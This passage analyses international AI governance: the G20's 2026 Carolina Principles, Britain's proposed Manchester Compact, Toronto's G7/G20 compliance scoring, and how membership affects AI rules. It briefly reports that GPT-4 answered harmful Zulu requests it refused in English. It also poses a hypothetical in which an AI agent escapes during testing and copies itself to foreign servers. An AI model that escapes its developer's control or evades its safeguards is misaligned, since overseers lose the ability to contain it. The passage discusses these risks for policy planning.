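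*ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026) reports that Kratsios said accepting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators. The ministers' joint statement (G20, 2026) also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. This approach makes a strong common regulator unlikely, but it protects the EU's AI Act as well as American deregulation.

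The ministers did not mention loss of control, reports of serious incidents or outside checks on a model before release, which are the subjects that most worry people who study frontier AI. They affirmed that consumers would determine which models best met their needs. Consumers have no way to find out what a model would do for a hostile government, though they can judge whether it writes a good letter.

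A third text, the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), is a voluntary pledge to train workers, with a blank space for the signatory's name. It does not specify an amount of money or a number of people to train.

### How the other members responded

Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety" but accepted the joint text. The EU also accepted it, although its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, warned about rogue AI models and said "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries".

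China sent a deputy commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, who supported a fair and broadly agreed global system of AI governance, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI standards and defended open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to catch up. The ministers agreed that standards should support open and non-discriminatory competition, but the statement does not mention the UN.

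TechRepublic suggests that China and the United States accepted the text because weak international limits help their companies. A simpler explanation is that China gave up nothing by accepting it. At about the same time, China accepted only part of a G20 finance statement because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

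IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported Lutnick's announcement that "all 20 countries" had agreed. That cannot be literally true, because the G20 has 19 countries and two unions as members, and the United States had left South Africa out. The ministers described themselves more carefully as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". Still, the United States, China and Russia all agreed to the text, and Stan points out that national governments may cite such language when they act at home.

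### What to expect at Miami

By early December 2026, the ministers' texts were the G20's only new agreement on AI for the year. The leaders will probably endorse the Carolina Principles in Miami or repeat parts of them, since their governments have already accepted the wording. There is little sign that they will add rules for frontier models. *Finale in Miami* (Brozus 2026), a paper from the German think tank SWP, calls the American G20 presidency disruptive.

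An expected meeting between Trump and Xi could matter more than the declaration. The G20's 2015 pledge against commercial hacking began as a deal between Obama and Xi, which other members then adopted. If the two governments reached even a narrow understanding on AI, Britain could build on it.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, said in September that Britain's expertise and good relations with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

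Burnham's warnings became sharper that autumn. On 29 November the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, wrote to him about the growing risks. The next day he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. A cyberattack had also just hit Britain's welfare ministry, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI.

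Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" whose central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails but leaves most of the difficult choices undecided.

| Proposed guardrail | What governments would still have to settle |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | What a developer has to prove before it trains or uses a stronger model |
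| Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly | Which events count as incidents, and how long a developer has to report one |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts, and whether they can examine models that a company uses only internally |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors | Whether this restricts models that anyone can download |

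A rule has to be specific to work. Britain's cybersecurity bill, for example, would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would be much easier to enforce than a promise to report "quickly". Providers could also face fines for neglecting security.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, for the members to discuss. This may be the most practical part of the plan. If testers in London and Tokyo use different methods to measure whether a model can evade human control, they cannot compare their results. The Versailles materials project solved a similar problem for laboratories in the 1980s. At Chapel Hill the ministers encouraged work on "measurement science for AI", so Britain can present common tests as continuing work the Americans have already accepted. Burnham has also offered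 other governments the institute's expertise, which avoids asking them to create a new body.

G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). This gives Britain nearly a year, though Barker suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) that Burnham's timetable could change greatly.

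The British government is putting the international agreement ahead of its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare companies from conflicting rules, but putting the agreement first is risky. Britain and the EU delayed parts of the last Basel banking rules while they waited for the United States. If Britain does the same with AI, a slow negotiation could leave it with neither an agreement nor a law.

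### Obstacles in Washington and Beijing

Burnham told reporters in September that Trump had acknowledged some of AI's risks, but the president has also called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX". The third guardrail would be especially difficult for Washington, because the independent experts would mostly be examining American companies. The administration intervenes when it sees a threat to national security, as it did in its order of 12 June, but that does not mean it would accept foreign advice on when to intervene.

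China might object to different parts of the plan. Its preference for the UN gives it a reason to resist standards written by a British agency. At Chapel Hill, Jiang described openness as part of AI's "genes". Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and a strict version of the fourth guardrail could mean asking them to stop. Independent checks would also raise the question of whether foreigners could examine Chinese models before release.

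Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, says Britain also faces disagreements within its government and a very tight timetable. It compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's in 2009, when Brown used the G20 chair to strengthen financial regulation.

### A club with both powers in it

The best argument for using the G20 is that it is the smallest standing club of leaders that includes both the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models. The G7 does not include China, and the UN has 193 members. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead that push but needs the support of both powers. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, had hoped the Johannesburg summit would show that the G20 could achieve "practical convergence" on AI.

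But a text needs the consent of both powers, so either can weaken it until it requires nothing. Britain could win agreement to a sentence about human control by dropping outside checks, but the result would be weaker than the Paris Call. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from Chatham House, suggests that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis. The comparison with Brown supports this view. In 2009 the members faced the same recession, and each gained when the others spent more. With AI, each of the two leading powers fears that limits would let the other get ahead.

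Britain could offer a stronger text for willing members to sign alongside the summit declaration, as Japan did at Osaka. But the United States and China both signed Japan's text, and the United States later abandoned its central aim. A smaller agreement might last longer. The American and Chinese governments could each name someone to call if an AI model escaped its developer's control, following the example of the G8's contact network for computer crime. Neither would have to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

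## Whether members keep their promises

Researchers at the University of Toronto score G7 and G20 members on whether they keep their summit promises. Their latest reports give the G7 80% for its 2025 promises and the G20 70% for those of 2024. These scores don't necessarily mean that governments do most of what they promise, because a member gets half marks for unfinished work and can get full marks for continuing an old programme. If G20 leaders agree on a Manchester Compact in 2027, the researchers may well score members on that too.

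### The first scores

*Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, a 1992 article by the economists von Furstenberg and Daniels, was the first systematic attempt to measure compliance. It examined 209 economic promises that were specific enough to measure, all from the summits of 1975 to 1989. They scored each promise by dividing the change a country achieved by the change it had promised. A government that promised to raise growth from 3% to 5% scored 0.5 if growth reached 4%, 0 if it stayed at 3%, and −0.5 if it fell to 2%. They made no allowance for bad luck.

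On average, the leaders delivered a little less than a third of what they had promised (0.317). They did much better on energy (0.668) than on inflation (0.222), which was the subject of 84 of the promises. Britain and Canada scored highest, though the differences between countries were too small to mean much.

Later researchers scored promises on the environment, debt and aid to Russia with only three values, −1, 0 and +1. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, report the results for 83 promises that Canada and the United States made between 1988 and 1995. The two countries averaged 81% on aid to Russia and −13% on biodiversity. Kokotsis and Daniels attributed much of the gap to differences between ministries. Finance ministries had close links to powerful international organisations and long-established procedures for following up on summits, while environment ministries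 were newer and weaker.

### How Toronto scores a promise

The G7 Research Group in Toronto has published a compliance report every year since 1996, and a sister group has covered the G20 since its first leaders' summit in 2008. Volunteers, many of them students, first identify the separate commitments in the summit texts. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) tells them to count statements that use verbs such as "pledge" and "agree", but not those that use "welcome" or "urge". A pledge to import less energy by conserving it and developing alternatives counts as two commitments because it names two measures.

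The group then selects about 20 G7 commitments and looks for public evidence of what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment.

At Kananaskis in 2025, the leaders promised to "foster a common understanding" of transnational repression, in which governments threaten, spy on or attack their critics abroad. They also promised to raise awareness of it and increase the consequences for those responsible. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) gave Canada, Britain, the United States and the EU +1, Japan 0, and France, Germany and Italy −1. The eight scores average 0.125, which the report rounds to +0.13. It converts the average to a percentage by adding 1 and multiplying by 50, which gives 56%.

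That figure is easy to misread because only half of the eight members fully complied. It would have been 50% even if all eight had started work and none had finished anything.

The three lowest scores also look harsh. All eight members issued a joint statement on Iranian transnational repression in September 2025 (G7 Rapid Response Mechanism (2025)), and in November the G7 published a set of tools for governments to use against the practice. If France, Germany and Italy had received 0 for taking part in this work, the result would have been 75%. The analysts may have wanted more action at home. *Transnational Repression in Italy*, by the Italian human rights group FIDU, says Italy has no laws or structures specifically for the problem.

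### Old percentages and new ones

The G8 Research Group in Toronto used to publish its average compliance scores as percentages without rescaling them. Its *G7/8 Compliance Assessments, Overall and by Issue, 1996-2002* (2003) gives +36.2% for the 1996 Lyon summit, which is equal to a score of +0.362.

| Summit | Average score | Percentage as published | Percentage by today's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
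| Lyon, 1996 | +0.36 | 36% | 68% |
| Denver, 1997 | +0.13 | 13% | 56% |
| Okinawa, 2000 | +0.81 | 81% | 91% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | +0.61 | 80% | 80% |

On a common scale, compliance was 12 points higher than after Lyon and 11 points lower than after Okinawa. The published figures use different scales, so comparing them directly would wrongly suggest that compliance had more than doubled since Lyon and was about the same as after Okinawa.

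Converting the economists' 0.317 in the same way gives 66%, but this would also be misleading. The economists gave 0 to a country that made no progress, whereas Toronto would normally give it −1, so the formula would convert no progress into 50%.

Kirton (2006), the Toronto group's director, wrote that compliance had risen over 31 years and that scholars had "no convincing solution" to the puzzle of why. The change of method may partly explain the rise. Early scores depended on results such as inflation, which governments only partly control, while later scores mostly measure what governments do.

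### The results for 2025

The final report on Kananaskis covers 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. The average compliance score was +0.61 (80%), well below the +0.83 (92%) that *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave for the year before.

| Member | 2024 promises | 2025 promises |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 98% | 95% |
| Canada | 95% | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 98% | 90% |
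| Germany | 95% | 78% |
| Italy | 93% | 78% |
| France | 90% | 73% |
| United States | 75% | 73% |
| Japan | 90% | 65% |

France, Germany, Italy and Japan account for more than four-fifths of the fall in scores. These four may have become less reliable, or the analysts may have chosen promises that suited them less. The United States was not the main reason for the fall, because its score was already low.

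The digital commitments did better than most of the others.

| Commitment from Kananaskis | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Promote investment in quantum technology | +1.00 | 100% |
| Work with developing countries to close digital divides | +0.88 | 94% |
| Sustain investment in helping smaller firms adopt AI | +0.75 | 88% |
| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 | 88% |
| Train people for jobs in the quantum sector | +0.75 | 88% |
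| Promote security that can resist quantum computers | +0.75 | 88% |
| Support countries with debt problems | +0.13 | 56% |
| Foster a common understanding of transnational repression | +0.13 | 56% |
| Develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets | −0.38 | 31% |

The six digital items average 91%, and the other fourteen average 76%. Both AI items are about using the technology, so the high scores don't show whether governments would keep a promise to test or restrict frontier models.

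The lowest score is puzzling because the leaders reaffirmed "the G7 Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals" at Evian, two weeks after the assessment ended, so they had evidently produced a roadmap by then. As with transnational repression, scoring each member separately can miss what the group does together.

### Longer averages and the G20

G7 members' compliance with their commitments averages 78% on all subjects and 74% on digital ones over all the years assessed, according to Scott. The digital figure comes from only 22 commitments. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) puts G20 compliance at 71% overall and 75% on digital subjects between 2008 and 2024.

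The latest G20 report, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025), assessed 13 of the 174 commitments made at the November 2024 summit and found average compliance of +0.40, or 70%. Brazil and the EU scored highest, at 92%, and China scored 77%. Compliance with a promise to work for more transparent digital platforms was 79%. The G20 had scored 86% on its 2020 promises and 73% on those of 2021, according to Daily Maverick (2022).

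The United States came last with 27%. The Biden administration had agreed to the Rio text, but Donald Trump was president for most of the period the report covers. The US score for its 2024 G7 promises also fell, from 95% in December 2024 to 75% by the following May. The method can evidently detect a large change in a government's policy.

Toronto also publishes a percentage score straight after each G7 summit. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) compared the Evian texts with goals that analysts had written beforehand, and gave 72% for the digital economy and 64% overall. These scores don't measure what governments did afterwards. An F is worth 45% on this scale, so a summit whose texts addressed none of the goals would still get 45%.

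### Choosing what to score

The analysts assessed 14% of the commitments from the G7's Kananaskis summit, 4% of those from its 2024 summit and 7% of those from the G20's Rio summit. If the 20 from Kananaskis were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, and the fall from 92% would probably still be real. But the analysts choose commitments to reflect the agenda and the host's priorities. For the G20, they also choose only commitments that members can at least partly meet within a year. This makes the assessment practical but favours quick promises over slow ones, such as the reform of IMF votes that took five years.

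The choice of subjects to assess probably did little to distort the 2025 result. Digital promises made up 47% of the Kananaskis total but only 30% of those assessed. Weighting them at 47% would raise the score to about 83%.

A more serious problem is that the scoring counts every commitment equally, however much it demands. In 2024 the members promised Ukraine a $50 billion loan and reaffirmed their support for a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine. Every member got +1 on both. The loan was large and unusual, while a government could keep the other promise mostly through diplomacy and statements.

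### The reply about easy promises

In *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, Kirton (2026) sorts commitments by their verbs to test whether members score well on compliance because they promise little. "Promote", "adopt" and "implement" count as ambitious, while "continue", "support" and "develop a roadmap" do not. At the halfway stage, compliance with the twelve ambitious promises from Kananaskis averaged 78%. Kokotsis likewise finds compliance of 86% with ambitious energy promises over the years and 81% with weak ones.

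Kirton's figure of 35% for the eight weak promises cannot be right. If the other twelve averaged 78% and these eight averaged 35%, the overall average would have been 61%, but it was 75%. The weak promises must have averaged about 71%. Kirton's "ambition-adjusted" score of 61% seems to come from halving the weak promises' scores.

Even with the correct figure, ambitious promises did slightly better than weak ones, which is some evidence against the charge. But the verb in a promise is a poor guide to how hard the promise is to keep. A promise to "promote" investment in quantum technology counts as ambitious, although any government with a research budget can keep it, while a promise of a roadmap counts as unambitious even though members have to produce a specific document. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic, 2000) had used a better but much slower test, which included asking whether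 a promise would change the status quo.

Many promises would fail that test. The G20 Research Group judged that most of the 195 commitments made at Johannesburg in 2025 were promises to continue what members were already doing.

### Credit for old plans

The Kananaskis promise to "sustain" investment in AI for small firms has the same weakness, because a member can get a full score without doing anything new. Canada and Germany were already paying for such help before the summit, and both scored +1. The coding manual accepts promises to continue a policy because they make it harder for a government to stop. That is reasonable, particularly when budgets are tight.

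The researchers know that members may promise what they already planned to do. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020) added guidance on "pre-compliance" and on the depth of a member's action. The analysts also count only what members do after the summit. But a government may plan a programme in March, promise it in June and launch it in September, so the launch date does not show whether the promise made a difference.

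### Volunteer coders

The researchers receive no direct funding for the G7 reports. They invite corrections and can revise a score when new evidence appears. Independent volunteers seem preferable to the main alternative, which is for governments to report on themselves, as they have done through a G7 working group since 2009, according to ADBI, the Asian Development Bank's research institute.

One doubtful judgement hardly affects a summit's overall score. Moving one member from 0 to +1 on one promise raises the score for that promise by six percentage points, but the average for all 20 by only 0.3. A consistent bias would matter much more. The analysts depend on public information, and volunteers in Toronto could easily miss a Japanese programme. The three members at the top of the 2025 ranking all publish extensively in English. But language cannot be the whole explanation, because the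 United States scored badly, and Britain and Canada also led in the economists' study, which relied on statistics.

### What would have happened without a summit

None of these scores shows what governments would have done if their leaders had never met. Von Furstenberg and Daniels wrote that they "dare not say" whether their positive average came from the summits or from leaders predicting changes that were already on the way.

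The economists later compared the promises with OECD forecasts from around the time of each summit. If the OECD expected inflation to fall from 6% to 5%, for example, a promise of 4% was ambitious but a promise of 5% was not. They rejected the hypothesis that the summits had neither ambition nor effect. Kokotsis and Daniels conclude that the promises were ambitious and that members complied weakly. Strictly, the test shows only that the summits had ambition, effect or both.

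The economist Marcel Fratzscher studied 76 G7 communiqués for a paper published in 2009 and found that exchange rates tended to move in the direction the G7 wanted. He thought this was because the members were good at recognising when a currency was out of line, not because their statements caused the correction. They would therefore have scored well on a compliance scale without deserving much credit for the result.

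Past scores can still help with prediction. Rapson and Kirton (2024) describe online simulators that use these scores to identify important promises members may not keep, so that leaders can pay more attention to them.

A low compliance score does not always mean that a summit failed. Most G20 members broke their 2008 pledge against protectionism, but no tariff war followed. The G20 averages 60% on crime and corruption, the lowest of any subject with more than one assessment. But this subject includes the work of the Financial Action Task Force, which has influenced countries outside the G7 and G20 for decades, and a yearly score for members does not measure that influence.

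## How membership affects legitimacy and effectiveness for AI

The Toronto researchers score only members, but rules for AI would also depend on governments that neither the G7 nor the G20 has admitted, such as Taiwan's. The G20 admitted the African Union in 2023, but in 2026 the United States, as chair, excluded South Africa, the only African country with its own seat.

### How the African Union got a seat

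In June 2009, Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, president of the UN General Assembly, held a conference on the financial crisis for the "G192", meaning every UN member. Few leaders of large economies came. Singapore took a less confrontational approach and formed the Global Governance Group with about 30 small and medium-sized countries, including Switzerland, Qatar and New Zealand. The group accepted that the G20 would go on meeting and asked it to consult non-members. Around the same time, Norway complained that the G20 was a "self-appointed group".

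G20 leaders responded by inviting guests, who have no right to return the following year, instead of adding members. At Seoul in 2010, they agreed to invite no more than five non-members to a summit, at least two of them from Africa.

The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, wanted a permanent G20 seat, and India took up its case as chair in 2023. G20 leaders admitted the AU at New Delhi that September. This raised the G20's share of the world's population from 65% to 80%, according to *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (Romero and Patrick, 2025).

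That figure counts people in Chad and people in India as represented in the same way. The AU and the Indian government each represent about 1.5 billion people, but India can settle its position within one government. The AU has to find a position that 55 governments accept, and its chair changes every year. It did adopt a continental AI strategy in July 2024, which gives its delegates an agreed starting point on AI.

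### South Africa's year outside

President Trump announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) traces the quarrel to his baseless claim that the country was allowing a genocide of white farmers, and to South Africa's court case accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza. The two governments also disagreed over the handover of the G20 presidency. The United States had boycotted the Johannesburg summit but offered to send an embassy official for the handover, and South Africa would not let its president hand over to someone so junior.

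The American list of G20 invitees on 30 October 2026 included President Putin. It still left out South Africa and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

No written rule governs exclusion from the G20. By convention, members decide membership by consensus, and ISS Today calls the American decision an unprecedented breach. Earlier attempts to exclude Russia had failed. When Australia considered keeping Putin away from the Brisbane summit in 2014, the foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that no single member could decide the group's character, and Australia invited him. In 2022 G7 governments pressed Indonesia's president, Joko Widodo, to exclude Russia, and he refused.

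In both cases the chair eventually supported inclusion, so neither case shows what would happen if the chair insisted on excluding a member. The host controls the building, accreditation and visas, so in practice it can exclude a member unless enough of the others are willing to stay away, as seven leaders did when they suspended Russia from the G8.

None of the objectors seems to have gone that far over South Africa. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said in July that "no country can decide on its own to disinvite a founding member", and asked the others to raise the matter in Florida (Channel Africa's *SA cannot be excluded from G20*). Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said on a visit that the decision would shut out an important African voice, according to Haberler's *Almanya, Güney Afrika'nın Aralık ayındaki G20 Zirvesi'ne davet edilmemesini eleştirdi* (2026). Izvestia,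 a Russian newspaper whose website receives state funding, reported in August that most members opposed the exclusion. The newspaper has an interest in showing Washington isolated, but the claim is plausible.

In an October speech, Chancellor Friedrich Merz repeated the German objection and described a "growth agenda" that Germany had proposed to the Americans for the summit (dpa-AFX's *Merz pocht auf Südafrikas Teilnahme am G20-Gipfel* (2026)). South Africa made it easier for the other members to carry on. Its ambassador in Washington said the country had moved on, would attend a business meeting linked to the G20, and was already talking to Britain about 2027 (Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026)).

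The decision has therefore had few consequences for the United States so far. Romero and Patrick warn that exclusion could become normal and that later chairs would retaliate. Exclusion could also make agreements on AI less effective. A chair that wants a text on frontier models and expects one member to object could reach a consensus by not inviting that member, but the excluded government would feel little obligation to follow the text. South Africa, for example, had no part in the Carolina Principles and could fairly say that they are not its own.

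### What each group covers

South Africa produces only about 0.4% of the world's output, so its absence hardly changes the G20's share. The gap between the G7 and the G20 is much larger, and it is wider in population than in computing power.

| Share of the world total | G7 countries | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 10% | About 80%, including the AU |
| Economic output in 2025 | About 44% | About 80% for its countries alone, nearly 90% with the rest of the EU and the AU |
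| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72–90% | 82–100% |
| Home of most leading AI developers | United States | United States and China |

The output figures follow IMF estimates at market exchange rates. The ranges for computing power come from *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. It puts the American share since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. The other 18% is spread over the rest of the world, including the other six G7 countries. Even if those six had all of it, the United States would still have four times as much.

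The American lead is growing. The United States received 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a report on the same research by Yam News, a Taiwanese site. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. Poleg, using a different Epoch database, finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train the largest models.

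On these figures, the G7 has much less collective power than it seems to have. Six of the seven governments could agree on a rule for frontier AI and still affect few of the companies concerned. By contrast, when the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), banks in every member country did a large share of international business, so each member had something to contribute.

### The suppliers outside

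Taiwan's exclusion is the most awkward. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would block its entry to the G20. Taiwan has no seat at the UN either, so moving the talks there would still leave it out.

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU represents it in the G20, but the Dutch government decides on export licences itself, so a promise by the EU delegation does not secure Dutch co-operation. The Netherlands can attend in its own right only as a guest. Singapore can also attend only as a guest, although it has been invited frequently and its government runs one of the more active AI safety institutes.

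Adding these three would still leave out some suppliers. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and records which of them each of 47 countries and territories provides. It counts what a country's companies supply separately from what is done on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but four are provided on Vietnam's territory, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign firms.

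Membership matters because countries that host factories and countries that host head offices can help in different ways. Vietnam can inspect a factory on its territory but may have no influence over the owner's designs, while Switzerland can put pressure on a head office but cannot inspect a plant abroad. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting either one does not by itself give a government control.

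### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The UN's advisory body on AI, a group of experts whom the secretary-general appointed in 2023, tried to measure who had taken part in writing the existing rules. In UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it examined seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles and the G20's, both from 2019
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI
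- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention

The G7 members were the only countries party to all of these. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were party to none, including 48 of 54 African countries, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every country in the western group was party to at least one.

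The first number is low partly because the sample includes a statement by G7 ministers, which only G7 members could join. Without that statement, the number of countries in all the remaining initiatives rises from seven to nine, but the second number does not change. The sample also omits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which the excluded countries did have a say. Both numbers count countries rather than people, and China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, which have large populations, had all accepted the G20 principles.

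Even with these corrections, most governments had no part in the texts that now guide companies.

### Shared tests

How much membership matters depends on what the rules are for. Common methods for testing models need the fewest participants. Laboratories in a few countries can run the same test on the same model, compare the results and publish a method that others may use. No single government has to consent, because a method is useful even if some countries ignore it.

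However, the testers need access to models. If the United States refused to take part and told its companies to refuse too, the others could test American models only after release, through the same public service as any customer. That would make the work much less useful for preventing harm. A Chinese refusal would matter less at first, because anyone can test the many Chinese models with public weights. But China might then develop its own methods, and neither side would trust the other's results.

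Wider participation would improve the tests themselves, because countries outside the G7 have knowledge of languages that its members need. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would often answer harmful requests in Zulu that it refused in English. Testers from the G7 countries alone could easily miss such a weakness. In 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint testing exercise in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, with partners that included Kenya.

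### Reporting incidents

Suppose an American developer loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent copies itself to rented servers in Malaysia and Finland. The developer would probably find out first. The US government can require the developer to report the escape, and Malaysian and Finnish officials can have the servers shut down. Malaysia belongs to neither the G7 nor the G20, and Finland takes part only through the EU.

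A reporting network, such as the G8's round-the-clock contacts for computer crime, gains from every country that joins. In most cases, one country's refusal would be tolerable. If Malaysia had no contact point, American investigators would lose hours looking for the right official there, but the network would still work in Finland.

A refusal by a country with leading developers would do much more harm, because most early warnings would come from there. The other members would learn of many incidents only when the effects reached them if the United States stayed out, and they would miss accidents at Chinese laboratories if China did. Both governments are therefore close to indispensable, although the American developers that signed the Paris Call could share some warnings voluntarily even if their government refused.

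The UN advisory body proposed that governments share serious AI incidents at a policy dialogue held twice a year. Governments could use these meetings to review past incidents, and the meetings would include countries that groups such as the G7 and G20 have not invited. But they would be too infrequent to deal with an emergency that required a response within hours, such as an AI agent copying itself.

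### Limiting frontier training

The third task is the hardest. Governments might agree to ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing, or to allow it only after developers meet safety conditions. Both the United States and China have to consent to such a limit. If the United States refused, the limit would miss most of the world's AI computing. It would still cover perhaps 90% if China refused, but that would not be enough.

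Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 of them to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in practice. If a Chinese company used a tenth of that total, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, for a single training run, it could carry out about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. That is about 70 times the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

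A limit on AI development that left out one large country would not stop the most dangerous work. It would probably also collapse, because neither American nor Chinese companies would accept it for long while a rival in the other country caught up.

Smaller countries matter mainly for enforcement. If a Gulf state offered to host a data centre for forbidden training, the chip suppliers could refuse to equip it, as long as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan co-operated with the United States. But smugglers evade such controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI.

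| Task | Whose consent is indispensable | What one refusal costs | Best starting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing methods | Nobody's for the methods; the United States and its developers for early access | A Chinese refusal risks rival methods; an American one removes most models before release | A few countries with good laboratories |
| Incident reporting | Nearly that of the United States and China | A blind spot, small for most countries and very large for these two | As many countries as possible |
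| A limit on frontier training | The United States and China; the chip suppliers for enforcement | Either large country can make it worthless | The two powers, then the suppliers |

The G20 includes both the United States and China, but in negotiations over a limit on AI training, its other members would mostly be additional governments that could object. Argentina, for example, has no frontier AI developer but could still block a text. If the United States and China first reached a bilateral agreement and the G20 endorsed it later, as happened with their 2015 pledge against commercial hacking, fewer governments would have to consent at the difficult stage.

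### Whom to bring in first

Many Western analysts would start by coordinating among allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have limited time to pull ahead. If they do, they could set standards first and offer access to other countries that comply. Allies can also share secrets about dangerous models that they would not show to China. The FATF and the missile regime both grew from a small Western core, but only the FATF later admitted China, in 2007.

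The FATF is an imperfect comparison because its members gave up little by admitting Chinese banks to the world's payment system, and they profited from the business. For AI, the most attractive inducement would be chips, which China needs badly. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to supply less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But a coalition that wants to pull ahead of China can't easily offer it the means to catch up. The June order against Anthropic's models also showed that the United States does not treat even its allies as entirely like-minded.

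Others want to include China from the start, as the Manchester Compact assumes. A British government has already done this once, when China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. A government that helps to write a rule has less reason to dismiss it as foreign. But including China would weaken the text, and Western officials would have to discuss dangerous capabilities without revealing how to produce them. Supporters can answer that a narrow agreement on emergency contacts requires sharing very few secrets.

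The case for the UN is strongest on input legitimacy. The advisory body argued that people everywhere should have a say in rules that affect them, and that AI crosses borders so easily that no group of states could expect to control it. The UN held its first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027.

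The UN has more difficulty with speed and expertise, and a General Assembly vote would not make the United States accept a limit on AI training. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls consolidating AI governance in one place premature and favors many overlapping efforts, because the technology changes so quickly. The UN's advisory body, more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest, asked for a scientific panel, a dialogue, a fund and a small office in the UN secretariat, and only raised the question of an international AI agency.

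Starting with allies makes sense for testing, because a small group can produce work that others will want to use, but it makes little sense for a limit on training, because China would have every reason to ignore a limit set without it. The UN is a good place for countries without frontier developers to learn about the risks and say what they need, but it is unlikely to settle issues that the United States and China have not settled between themselves.

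### Copying older bodies

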